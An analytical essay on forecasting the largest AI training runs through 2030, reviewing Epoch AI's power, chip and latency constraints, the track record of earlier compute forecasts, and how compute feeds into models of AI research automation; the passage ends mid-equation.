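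Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that chip utilization in a three-month run starts to fall well before this limit, at about 1e28 FLOP. It falls because, when more chips share the same work, each does less arithmetic for every number it fetches or sends. The fastest links available in 2024 would postpone the problem until about 1e30 FLOP, and no run could exceed about 1e31 with current methods. A run of 2e29 FLOP would therefore have to use those faster links, take longer than three months or operate at lower utilization.

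Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better hardware could raise these limits by at most two orders of magnitude. To go further, developers would need larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. Their calculation leaves out some of the data traffic in real models, so the actual limits may be lower. Epoch's latency ceiling is partly based on their calculation, so the two estimates are not independent.

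### How the uncertainties combine

Suppose a developer has 30 million H100-equivalents and trains for 90 days with 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. The run uses about 2e29 FLOP. Now suppose that the number of chips could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the running time by a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale these errors are 0.48 and 0.30 orders of magnitude. If they are independent, they sometimes offset each other, and the combined error is

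√(0.48² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.57 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.7

| How the two errors are related | Combined error | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | factor of 3.7 | 5e28 to 7e29 |
| Always in the same direction | factor of 6 | 3e28 to 1.2e30 |
| Always in opposite directions | factor of 1.5 | 1.3e29 to 3e29 |

Epoch AI included such relationships in its simulation. It assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production, since heavy investment would increase both. It assumed a correlation of −0.7 between run length and improvements in chip efficiency, because developers have less reason to keep runs short when chips are improving slowly.

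One of the published correlations seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch assumes a correlation of +0.5 between run length and growth in power capacity, because it expects developers to train for longer if power is scarce. That reasoning implies a negative correlation, which would narrow the range for power.

The lowest of several uncertain ceilings tends to be lower than any one of them considered alone. For example, if power and chips each allow either 1e29 or 1e30 FLOP with equal probability, and the two are independent, both allow a run of 1e30 only a quarter of the time. With four such constraints, the probability falls to about 6%. Correlation reduces this effect. If power and chips always rose and fell together, the probability would be one half.

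If Epoch's ceilings on 2030 training compute are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution matching its published interval, the lowest ceiling has a median of about 1e29 FLOP and an 80% interval from roughly 1e28 to 7e29. The chance that all of them exceed 2e29 FLOP is only about a third. Correlation between the ceilings would raise that chance to no more than about half, because the power ceiling alone falls below 2e29 about half the time.

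"Likely feasible" is therefore a stronger claim than the published ranges alone support. It is easier to defend if the ranges are too cautious, and Epoch did make some cautious choices. It left out synthetic data and assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, although it thought a determined developer could get much more power.

### How much the growth rate matters

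A forecaster can also ignore the ceilings and extend the trend for five and a half years, from Grok 4 in mid-2025 to the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP.

| Growth per year | Total growth | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5× | 150× | 8e28 FLOP |
| 3× | 420× | 2e29 FLOP |
| 4× | 2,000× | 1e30 FLOP |
| 5× | 7,000× | 3.5e30 FLOP |

Doubling the annual growth rate from 2.5× to 5× makes the projected 2030 run about 45 times as large. The lowest rate is Epoch AI's measured growth rate for the computing power of new chips, so using it assumes that training runs grow in line with chip sales. The highest is the trend for frontier language models since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would exceed the top of the 2024 range for the power limit.

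Growth in training compute can slow to 3× a year and still reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. In that sense, Epoch's 2024 figure is now easier to reach, because Grok 4 was already ten times as large as the largest runs Epoch knew of when it made the estimate. But the required growth rate rises the longer developers go without a larger run. If no developer had trained anything larger than Grok 4 by November 2026, the required rate would be about 4.2× a year.

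### Forecasts that start from the trend

*AI in 2030* takes the past trend as its default and examines what might break it. Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing 4–5× a year, reaching about 1e29 FLOP by 2030. The largest run would need about 10 GW of power and a cluster costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI thinks the most credible causes of a departure from the trend are a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up growth.

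The report also describes the 2030 run as 1,000 times larger than the leading models when the report was published. A run 1,000 times larger than Grok 4 would use 5e29 FLOP, five times the stated 1e29. The 1e29 figure is probably rounded to the order of magnitude, so it doesn't differ meaningfully from a forecast of 2e29.

The world's supply of chips is a more serious constraint. Epoch estimated that a frontier run occupied about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity, and that this capacity would grow 2.3× a year. If training compute grew 4× a year and runs stayed the same length, one run would occupy 40% of capacity after five years. At 5× a year, it would need 120%. Longer runs would need less capacity at once, but Epoch expects run lengths to level off and cites evidence that they have stabilized at around two months. Capacity has since grown faster than Epoch assumed. If it grew 2.7×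 a year, one run would occupy 18% of it after five years of 4× growth in training compute, or 54% after five years of 5× growth. Even for a very large developer, only 4× growth looks possible.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of large models instead of the size of the largest one. It first projects the largest run from spending, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then assumes other models' training compute will be distributed below the largest run's much as it has been since 2010, and draws a projected number of models from that distribution.

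| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

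With the forecast's central values for chips and run length, the three budgets would pay for runs of roughly 4e28, 3e29 and 1e30 FLOP. The middle value is close to the 2024 estimate, but Epoch had already lowered the budget behind it. Epoch first assumed $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one, then reduced both because all the training runs together would have needed too much power. Even after the reduction, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW for training, which Epoch considers plausible but unlikely.

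The model counts are limited evidence about the size of the largest run. By 2030, 1e26 FLOP will be far below the frontier, so the number of models above that threshold will depend more on how many medium-sized models developers release than on the size of the biggest. Epoch also counts only notable models and treats all versions trained from the same base model as one. It warns that the true number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be at least four times its projection.

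### What has changed since 2024

| Input | Assumption in 2024 | Later evidence | Effect on feasible FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest single site | 1–5 GW by 2030 | Nearly 1 GW in 2026, and at least 2 GW planned for Hyperion | Raises the low end |
| Growth in chip capacity | about 1.9–2.9× a year | 2.5× a year since 2024 | Raises the middle slightly |
| Chip energy efficiency | 1.28× a year | Mostly 1.3–1.4× a year | Raises it |
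| Run length | 2–9 months | Perhaps levelling off at 2–4 months | Lowers it |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | 26% | about 5% for all of OpenAI's R&D in 2025 | Lowers it |

The bottom of the range looks too low given the evidence on single sites. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In 100 days, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, these could perform about 2.6e28 FLOP, which is already above the low end of the 2024 power-based range for 2030.

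Like Google, OpenAI split a training run between sites for GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), although the distances between the data centres are not public. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites an internal OpenAI forecast that the company's capacity will rise from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI would have perhaps 15–20 million H100-equivalents. Half of them could perform 5e28 to 7e28 FLOP in 100 days, but only if OpenAI meets its forecast and can connect the sites.

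The share of chips available for one run is the weakest of the 2024 assumptions. As with power, Epoch assumed that the best-supplied company would hold about a third of the chips and use 80% of its share for a single run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11% of the AI compute in operation, and it had used only about half of its compute that year for R&D, including experiments.

The result depends heavily on the share of the world's chips that one training run uses. If growth in chip sales slows to 1.7× a year from 2028, the world will have about 500 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. A 100-day run could reach 9e29 FLOP if it used 26% of them, the same as Epoch's 2024 median for chips, but only 1.7e29 if it used 5%. Leading developers may have a larger share by then, since their compute is growing faster than the industry's, but one company having a third of the world's chips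 would be a big change from 2025.

Together, these changes raise the low end of the feasible range more than the middle. A training run of 5e28 FLOP by 2030 now looks feasible unless the current buildout stops. About 2e29 FLOP is still a sensible central estimate. A run of 1e30 FLOP would require plentiful chips, more than 10 GW of connected power and a developer willing to commit most of its capacity to one model.

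### From feasible to likely

Developers' largest training run will probably be smaller than the largest they could make. Josh You told Transformer that using about half of OpenAI's chips for three months on a single run "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts a slower path, similar to Nesov's, with 5 GW training systems between 2029 and 2031 that cost at least $50 billion a year for training alone. Epoch's 2024 study calculated that 5 GW would support about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days.

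If training runs grow in line with chip sales, the largest run of 2030 will use 8e28 FLOP. *AI in 2030* gives a figure of 1e29. About 1e29 FLOP is therefore a reasonable guess, which is half the central estimate of what is feasible. The actual figure could easily be three times higher or lower, and the error could be larger if revenue falls short or if developers put most of their new capacity into inference and experiments.

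## How earlier compute forecasts turned out

Several forecasts of training compute and its cost have passed their target dates. Some were far too high and others far too low.

### Extending the 2018 trend

OpenAI's 2018 study *AI and Compute* found that the compute of the largest systems doubled every 3.4 months. A 2022 paper of the same title by Lohn and Musser, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked out what this rate would mean for later models. It measures compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 1e15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

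If the trend had continued, training the largest model would have taken 20,000 petaFLOPS-days by the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and just over a million by the end of 2021. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600. The last two rows of the table extend the projection beyond 2021 at the same growth rate.

| Date | Largest run on the 2018 trend | Actual run | Trend too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
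| May 2020 | 1.7e24 FLOP | GPT-3, 3.1e23 FLOP | 5.5× |
| March 2023 | about 1.7e27 FLOP | GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP | 80× |
| July 2025 | about 5e29 FLOP | Grok 4, 5e26 FLOP | 1,000× |

The error lay in the growth rate, which may already have fallen before OpenAI published the trend.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* uses a six-month doubling time from a 2022 study. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 3.7e26 FLOP by July 2025, close to Grok 4's training compute. But the same study also fitted a separate trend to unusually large models, with a doubling time of 9.9 months. Starting from GPT-3, that trend gives only 2.3e25 FLOP by the same date, more than 20 times too low. A forecaster interested in the largest training runs would have had good reason to choose the slower trend, so the more accurate rate was not the obvious choice at the time.

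### CSET on when costs would end the trend

Lohn and Musser extended the trend to show that it could not last. At Google's prices, a petaFLOPS-day cost about $450, so a training run that kept to the trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, which they put at $13.25 billion, and by June 2026 more than US GDP. Cheaper computing would delay that last point only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

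They also estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need all of them for three years. They thought the 35 million estimate was probably too high, and it seems to have been much too high, since Nvidia, the largest supplier, had shipped only 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips in total by October 2025. But compute on that trend grew tenfold in less than a year, so even a tenfold error in the number of chips moves the projected date by only about a year.

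Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would not continue. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 for an estimated $390 million, less than a training run on the trend would have cost in 2021.

Lohn and Musser were less successful at predicting what would follow. They expected compute to keep growing more slowly, with progress relying far more on better algorithms, better hardware and specific applications than on massive increases in compute. Algorithms did improve, but the compute used in the largest known training run also grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Growth of 4× a year may be affordable even if 11× is not. *Projecting compute trends* cites Lohn and Musser, along with a 2018 analysis by Carey, for the view that compute cannot outgrow Moore's law by a wide margin for many years. By the time xAI released Grok 4, compute had outgrown it by a wide margin for another three and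 a half years.

One earlier forecast of GPT-4's training compute was surprisingly close. It was based on a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, which would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days. That is 3.9e25 FLOP, less than twice Epoch's later estimate of 2.1e25. The close match was probably partly luck, because that much compute could train a model of that size on only about 370 billion tokens. That is one token for every 47 parameters, far below the 20 tokens per parameter in the later Chinchilla rule.

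### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record on general forecasting questions) and 89 experts about many future risks. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives median answers of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. About a third of the experts on these questions worked in fields other than AI or existential risk.

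Both medians were far too low. The central cost estimate for GPT-4.5 is 11 times the superforecasters' figure and 6.5 times the experts', and even the low estimate of $130 million exceeds both. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so a strict reading of the question might exclude it. But GPT-4 cost around $100 million, and Dean dates its training to mid-2022, though OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. Forecasters could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, so by then OpenAI had probably already spent more than either group expected anyone to spend by the end of 2024.

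The forecasters' reasons quoted by Hadshar show how the 2018 trend misled people even after it failed. One team noted that a training run that followed the trend would have cost $0.2–1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, and concluded that costs had flattened. Others pointed to budget cuts at Meta and Google, or expected cheaper computing to offset the demand for larger models. Another team thought a shortage of data would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla. Forecasters who gave higher figures stressed competition between rich companies and the commercial value of AI, which turned out to be better guides.

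The answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that superforecasters expected spending to grow 6–11% a year and experts expected 6–20%. Epoch's range at the time was 34–91%. The forecasters' rates are averages over 26 years, so a few years of rapid growth cannot refute them. But at 11% a year, $35 million would grow to only about $530 million by 2050, and GPT-4.5 may already have cost more than that.

A separate question was about how much compute developers would need to train an image classifier that matched AlexNet. The answers imply efficiency gains of roughly 1.2× to 1.7× a year, compared with about 3× in the best-known estimate for language models. The comparison is loose because few researchers were still trying to match AlexNet. One team noted that nobody had submitted a new result to OpenAI's public record of such gains.

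The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's tournament now have known outcomes. The summary does not discuss training costs, but its results for AI benchmarks show the same tendency. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. To apply that rule to compute, a forecaster would first have had to choose between several very different trends.

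### A slowdown after GPT-5

In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips per training run would slow significantly right after GPT-5, citing power constraints. The post assumed that GPT-5 would train on about 250,000 chips drawing 250 MW, and that the next model would need ten times as many chips, drawing 2.5 GW. No data centre that large existed, and if building one took four years, the number of chips could grow only about 1.8× a year.

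Commenters replied that developers could train across several sites, and the author added a note that the claim was probably wrong. The assumption about GPT-5 also failed, since GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Large sites have grown faster than the post assumed. The largest data centre it mentioned drew 150 MW, while the largest in November 2026 has about 1,037 MW of IT power, a growth rate of more than 2× a year. No developer has published the number of chips used per run, so it is unknown whether its growth slowed after GPT-5. A forecast given a 33% probability would not count as a failure either way.

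### AI 2027

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario covers both the world's chips and the training runs of a fictional leading company modeled on OpenAI. The later figures in the table come mostly from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
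| Leading company's average compute in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | OpenAI grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million during the year |
| Leading company's compute spending in 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16 billion at OpenAI |
| Training run ending in May 2025 ("Agent-0") | 1e27 FLOP | Grok-3, 4.6e26; GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 or 2.1e26 |
| Training run ending in February 2026 ("Agent-1") | 4e27 FLOP | Grok 4, 5e26, the largest known |

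Dean's forecast was good on both chips and spending, though its spending figure was, if anything, a little low. Dean expected the leading company to spend $30–40 billion on compute in 2026, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion.

The scenario's training runs were too large compared with actual ones. Agent-0 has about twice the compute of Grok-3 and 5 to 16 times that of GPT-4.5, depending on which of Epoch's estimates is right. Agent-1 has eight times the compute of Grok 4. Agent-2, the next run, would use 2e28 FLOP between April 2026 and March 2027, 40 times as much as Grok 4. It is too early to check that forecast.

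Most of this gap probably comes from how Dean divided the company's compute. He assumed that 40% of it would go to training runs, which he counted as training for a single model, and that only 4% would go to research experiments in 2024. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs that year, or 7% of its compute spending. Reducing Agent-0's share from 40% to 7% gives about 1.8e26 FLOP, close to the higher estimate for GPT-4.5. The two categories do not match exactly, since Dean's may include unreleased models, but the calculation suggests that OpenAI had enough chips for the forecast run and used them for other work. Dean had called his assumptions about compute use a best guess and his chip forecast uncertain but informed.

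*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, similarly found compute growth mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. Its best guess, which it stressed was extremely uncertain, was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. This conflicts with Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which is at least twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5. The error in the Agent-1 forecast could therefore be larger than the table shows, or much of it could disappear if a company has secretly trained a bigger model.

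The overall estimate was that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with each category weighted equally. Weighting each of the 15 graded predictions equally raised the average pace to 75%. Seven of those predictions concern compute, so the compute forecasts did better than the scenario as a whole.

### The question about 1e27 FLOP

The next test is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which opened on 17 September 2025. Participants estimate the chance that a model published by the end of May 2027 will have used at least 1e27 FLOP, with separate estimates for US and non-US developers.

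A run of that size would need only twice the compute of Grok 4, the largest known model when the question opened. Growth of 1.44× a year would reach it in time, and growth of 4× a year would take the largest run to about 7e27 FLOP. OpenAI alone had more than enough chips for it by the end of 2025.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on measurement. The organizers will rely on developers' statements or, failing those, on Epoch's estimates. They will accept even a speculative estimate from Epoch as enough for a "yes". If a developer discloses nothing, the organizers will wait for Epoch, which has no figure for many recent closed models. A company could train such a model and leave no way to settle the question. The organizers will void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already passed the threshold.

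In October 2025, traders in a small play-money market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave a 57% chance that there would be a public model trained with 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2025. Epoch's July 2026 summary still listed Grok 4, which was below that threshold, as the largest known training run.

### Patterns in the errors

AI 2027 gives some evidence that totals are easier to forecast than single runs. Chip companies plan production years ahead, while the size of a training run depends on one company's decision. But Dean forecast the 2025 chip stock only eight months in advance, when nearly half of those chips already existed. His figure for the chips added during 2025 was 11 million, against about 13 million in Epoch's count, a larger error than for the stock. Forecasts of totals can also be badly wrong, as Lohn and Musser's figure of 35 million accelerators a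 year was.

Some earlier compute forecasts were too high and others too low. Extending the 2018 trend and assuming that a leading company would put 40% of its compute into one model both gave figures that were far too high. Forecasters who expected money or power to run out soon predicted too little compute because they underestimated how much companies would invest. However, the biological anchors report, an older forecast of advanced AI, was fairly close on spending but far too low on algorithmic progress, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

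There are very few of these cases, and they are not independent because they concern the same few companies during one investment boom. The surge in spending after ChatGPT affected nearly all of them. The tournament's spending question is the only case in which a large group recorded numerical forecasts years ahead for a date that has now passed. Its medians were probably 6 to 11 times too low after just over two years. AI 2027's compute figure for Agent-1 was 8 times that of the largest known run after less than a year. Given errors of this size, a margin of three times in either direction around 1e29 FLOP is narrow for the largest run of 2030.

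## How compute enters forecasts of AI that automates research

To turn a FLOP forecast into a date for an AI capability, forecasters must assume something about what the compute can achieve. Some estimate how much compute a sufficiently capable model would need and when a developer could afford it. Others simulate AI systems that speed up AI research, or extend a measured trend in capability and link it to compute growth.

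### The biological anchors report

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, and she responded in 2020 with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

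Nobody knew how many FLOP it would take to train such a model, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived several estimates from it. They all assume the training methods of 2020, and Epoch AI summarizes them as follows:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
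| Short horizon | A network as fast as the brain, with feedback within 1,000 seconds | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same speed, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

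The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. "Horizon" here means how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might get none for years. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

She then projected how much compute developers could afford, and how much better methods would reduce the requirement.

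| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2–3 years | About 3× a year, in the best-known estimate |
| Compute per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold gain | About the same until 2023, then 1.49× a year |
| Spending on the largest run | Rises fast until 2025, then doubles every 2 years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | About 3.5× a year |

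Combining the requirement with these projections gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply that affordable training compute grows about 1.9× a year. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would lead to a training run of only 1.5e28 FLOP at the end of 2030. But her larger error was in estimating algorithmic efficiency. She relied on an OpenAI study of image classifiers that had found a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7× a year, and assumed slower progress than that.

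This error affects the estimate when we convert a 2030 run of 1e29 FLOP into the FLOP needed to match it with 2020 methods.

| Growth in efficiency | Gain from 2020 to 2030 | Equivalent in 2020 methods | Weight of the anchors whose median it exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 16× | 1.6e30 FLOP | 5% |
| 3× a year | 59,000× | 6e33 FLOP | 30% |
| 6× a year | 60 million× | 6e36 FLOP | 60% |

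Each anchor has a wide distribution around its median, so the weights are not probabilities of transformative AI by 2030. Extending 6× a year over a decade is also questionable. Even so, the choice of efficiency rate matters much more than the size of the run. In the first two rows, a run three times larger or smaller would exceed the same anchors.

### Objections to the requirement

In a 2026 retrospective on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with getting the importance of scale right and foreseeing the AI boom. He considers her date in the 2050s no longer plausible and says the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

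Faster growth in inputs explains why the forecast date moved, but it doesn't show that the FLOP requirement was right. An AI system need not learn the way a brain or evolution does, so the computation in a human childhood may be a poor guide to how much a model needs for training. Epoch AI attributes an objection of this kind to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk. Nobody can check the requirement until someone trains a transformative model, which is too late to help the forecast.

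Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method but still finds it useful. His Cold Takes essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, treats the anchors as limits on the plausible dates, which is a better use of them than predicting a specific date. Training one huge model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so if a cheaper route exists, AI could arrive earlier than the calculated date. The bound is soft, however, because regulation or some other bottleneck could delay a model that developers can already afford.

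Epoch AI later tried to estimate the requirement without using the brain as a reference. Its Direct Approach estimates how much compute a model would need before its text became hard to distinguish from human writing. This also gives a soft upper bound and relies on judgement. One input describes how quickly trained people can tell real text from generated text. Epoch had no reliable data on this, so it polled its own staff. Their median estimate for this input was 53, and the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290.

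The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, which looked extreme then and is now a common view. But the roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI for 2010.

### Models in which AI speeds up research

Cotra's projection treats algorithmic progress as a trend that continues at its own pace. Tom Davidson's framework of 2023 adds the possibility that AI does some of the work. It splits AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks, and repeats the same steps for each period:

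1. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines what share of the research tasks AI can do.
3. AI labour, human labour and compute for experiments produce new research.
4. The research raises efficiency, though each further gain takes more effort than the last.

AI that automates research needs compute to train the models, run them as researchers and test their ideas. Davidson took the compute needed for full automation from the biological anchors, then estimated how much less would be enough to automate 20% of tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

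With Davidson's original settings, human-level AI arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data, the median falls to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Roughly a decade of the forecast thus depended on assumptions about how fast compute and efficiency would grow, although the published comparison does not separate their effects. *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model, also includes the wider economy, where automation raises output and part of that output pays for more compute. Its median settings give 2034.

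The main milestone in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire programming staff. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the project extrapolates measurements by METR, a US non-profit that tests AI agents, instead of using the brain as a reference. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The project guesses which horizon an Automated Coder would need and calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it.

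In this calculation, compute trains the models and limits how many experiments researchers can run, however fast AI writes the code. Dean expected experiments to take about 35% of the leading company's compute in 2027, and running the AI researchers to take only 5–10%. In most of the project's simulations, better software still contributes more than half of the progress.

The December 2025 model put a milestone similar to the Automated Coder in December 2031, using the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. The project's earlier model had given January 2027. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller AI speedup before coding is fully automated, and one year from other revised parameters. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, as did counting experiment compute as an input to research.

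Two years is a substantial effect, but a single assumption about time horizons can have a larger one. The project prefers to assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the previous one. If every doubling takes the same amount, Daniel Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder becomes five years later, 2034. METR found that varying this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

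### The 2026 updates

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These changes had little to do with compute. Newly tested models had continued the fast growth in time horizons since 2024, and the forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one year.

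Part of the faster growth may come from a change in the tests. METR had replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1, and Costa compared seven systems measured on both. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, a 5.5-month doubling time would become about 4.6 months without any change in the models.

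In its next update, AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI company revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the programmers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20× for an Automated Coder, so the time remaining is

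log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4×, which would leave 13 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04×, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would leave 44 months. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

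All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland also looked at results from the simple uplift model before settling his own inputs for it.

The full model includes compute, but the simple uplift formula does not. The project had not updated its compute projections since December 2025, even though one of the forecasters had come to expect more investment. It had, however, changed how the full model combines compute and software. A better method used to raise the value of all past training compute immediately, but now it improves an AI model only through further training. This change makes forecast progress after the Automated Coder somewhat slower.

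### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see how much each one matters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces them to eight. If AI can do a share f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so human labour per remaining task rises from L to L ÷ (1 − f). Efficiency S then grows at the rate

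dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where C is compute, α and ζ describe how much labour and compute help, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C × S. AI never automates everything, but at f = 0.99 each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour.

Kwa assumed that compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly. His median date for 99% automation is mid-2032. The date depends most on β and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. He used the same compute path in every simulation, so his sensitivity analysis does not show how a compute slowdown would affect the date.

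In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and effective compute has to grow about 2 million-fold for AI to do 99% of them. That would take roughly 5.7 years if compute and efficiency kept growing at his starting rates of 2.6× and 5× a year.

| Assumption | 99% automation |
| --- | --- |
| Starting rates continue | Autumn 2031 |
| Compute grows 1.6× a year | End of 2032 |
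| Efficiency grows 3× a year | Early 2033 |
| Automation needs the least extra effective compute in Kwa's range | Start of 2029 |
| Automation needs the most | Spring 2034 |

In this calculation, having three times as much compute throughout, or a third as much, moves the date by only five months. But the calculation understates the role of compute, because it assumes that efficiency grows at the same rate even when researchers have less compute for experiments.

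### A compute slowdown and time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume the opposite, that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. The paper calculates how time horizons would change if compute growth slowed.

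They start with a horizon Y that depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and efficiency A. If Y follows a power law with exponent γ, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so halving it turns 4× a year into 2×. For efficiency, they use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

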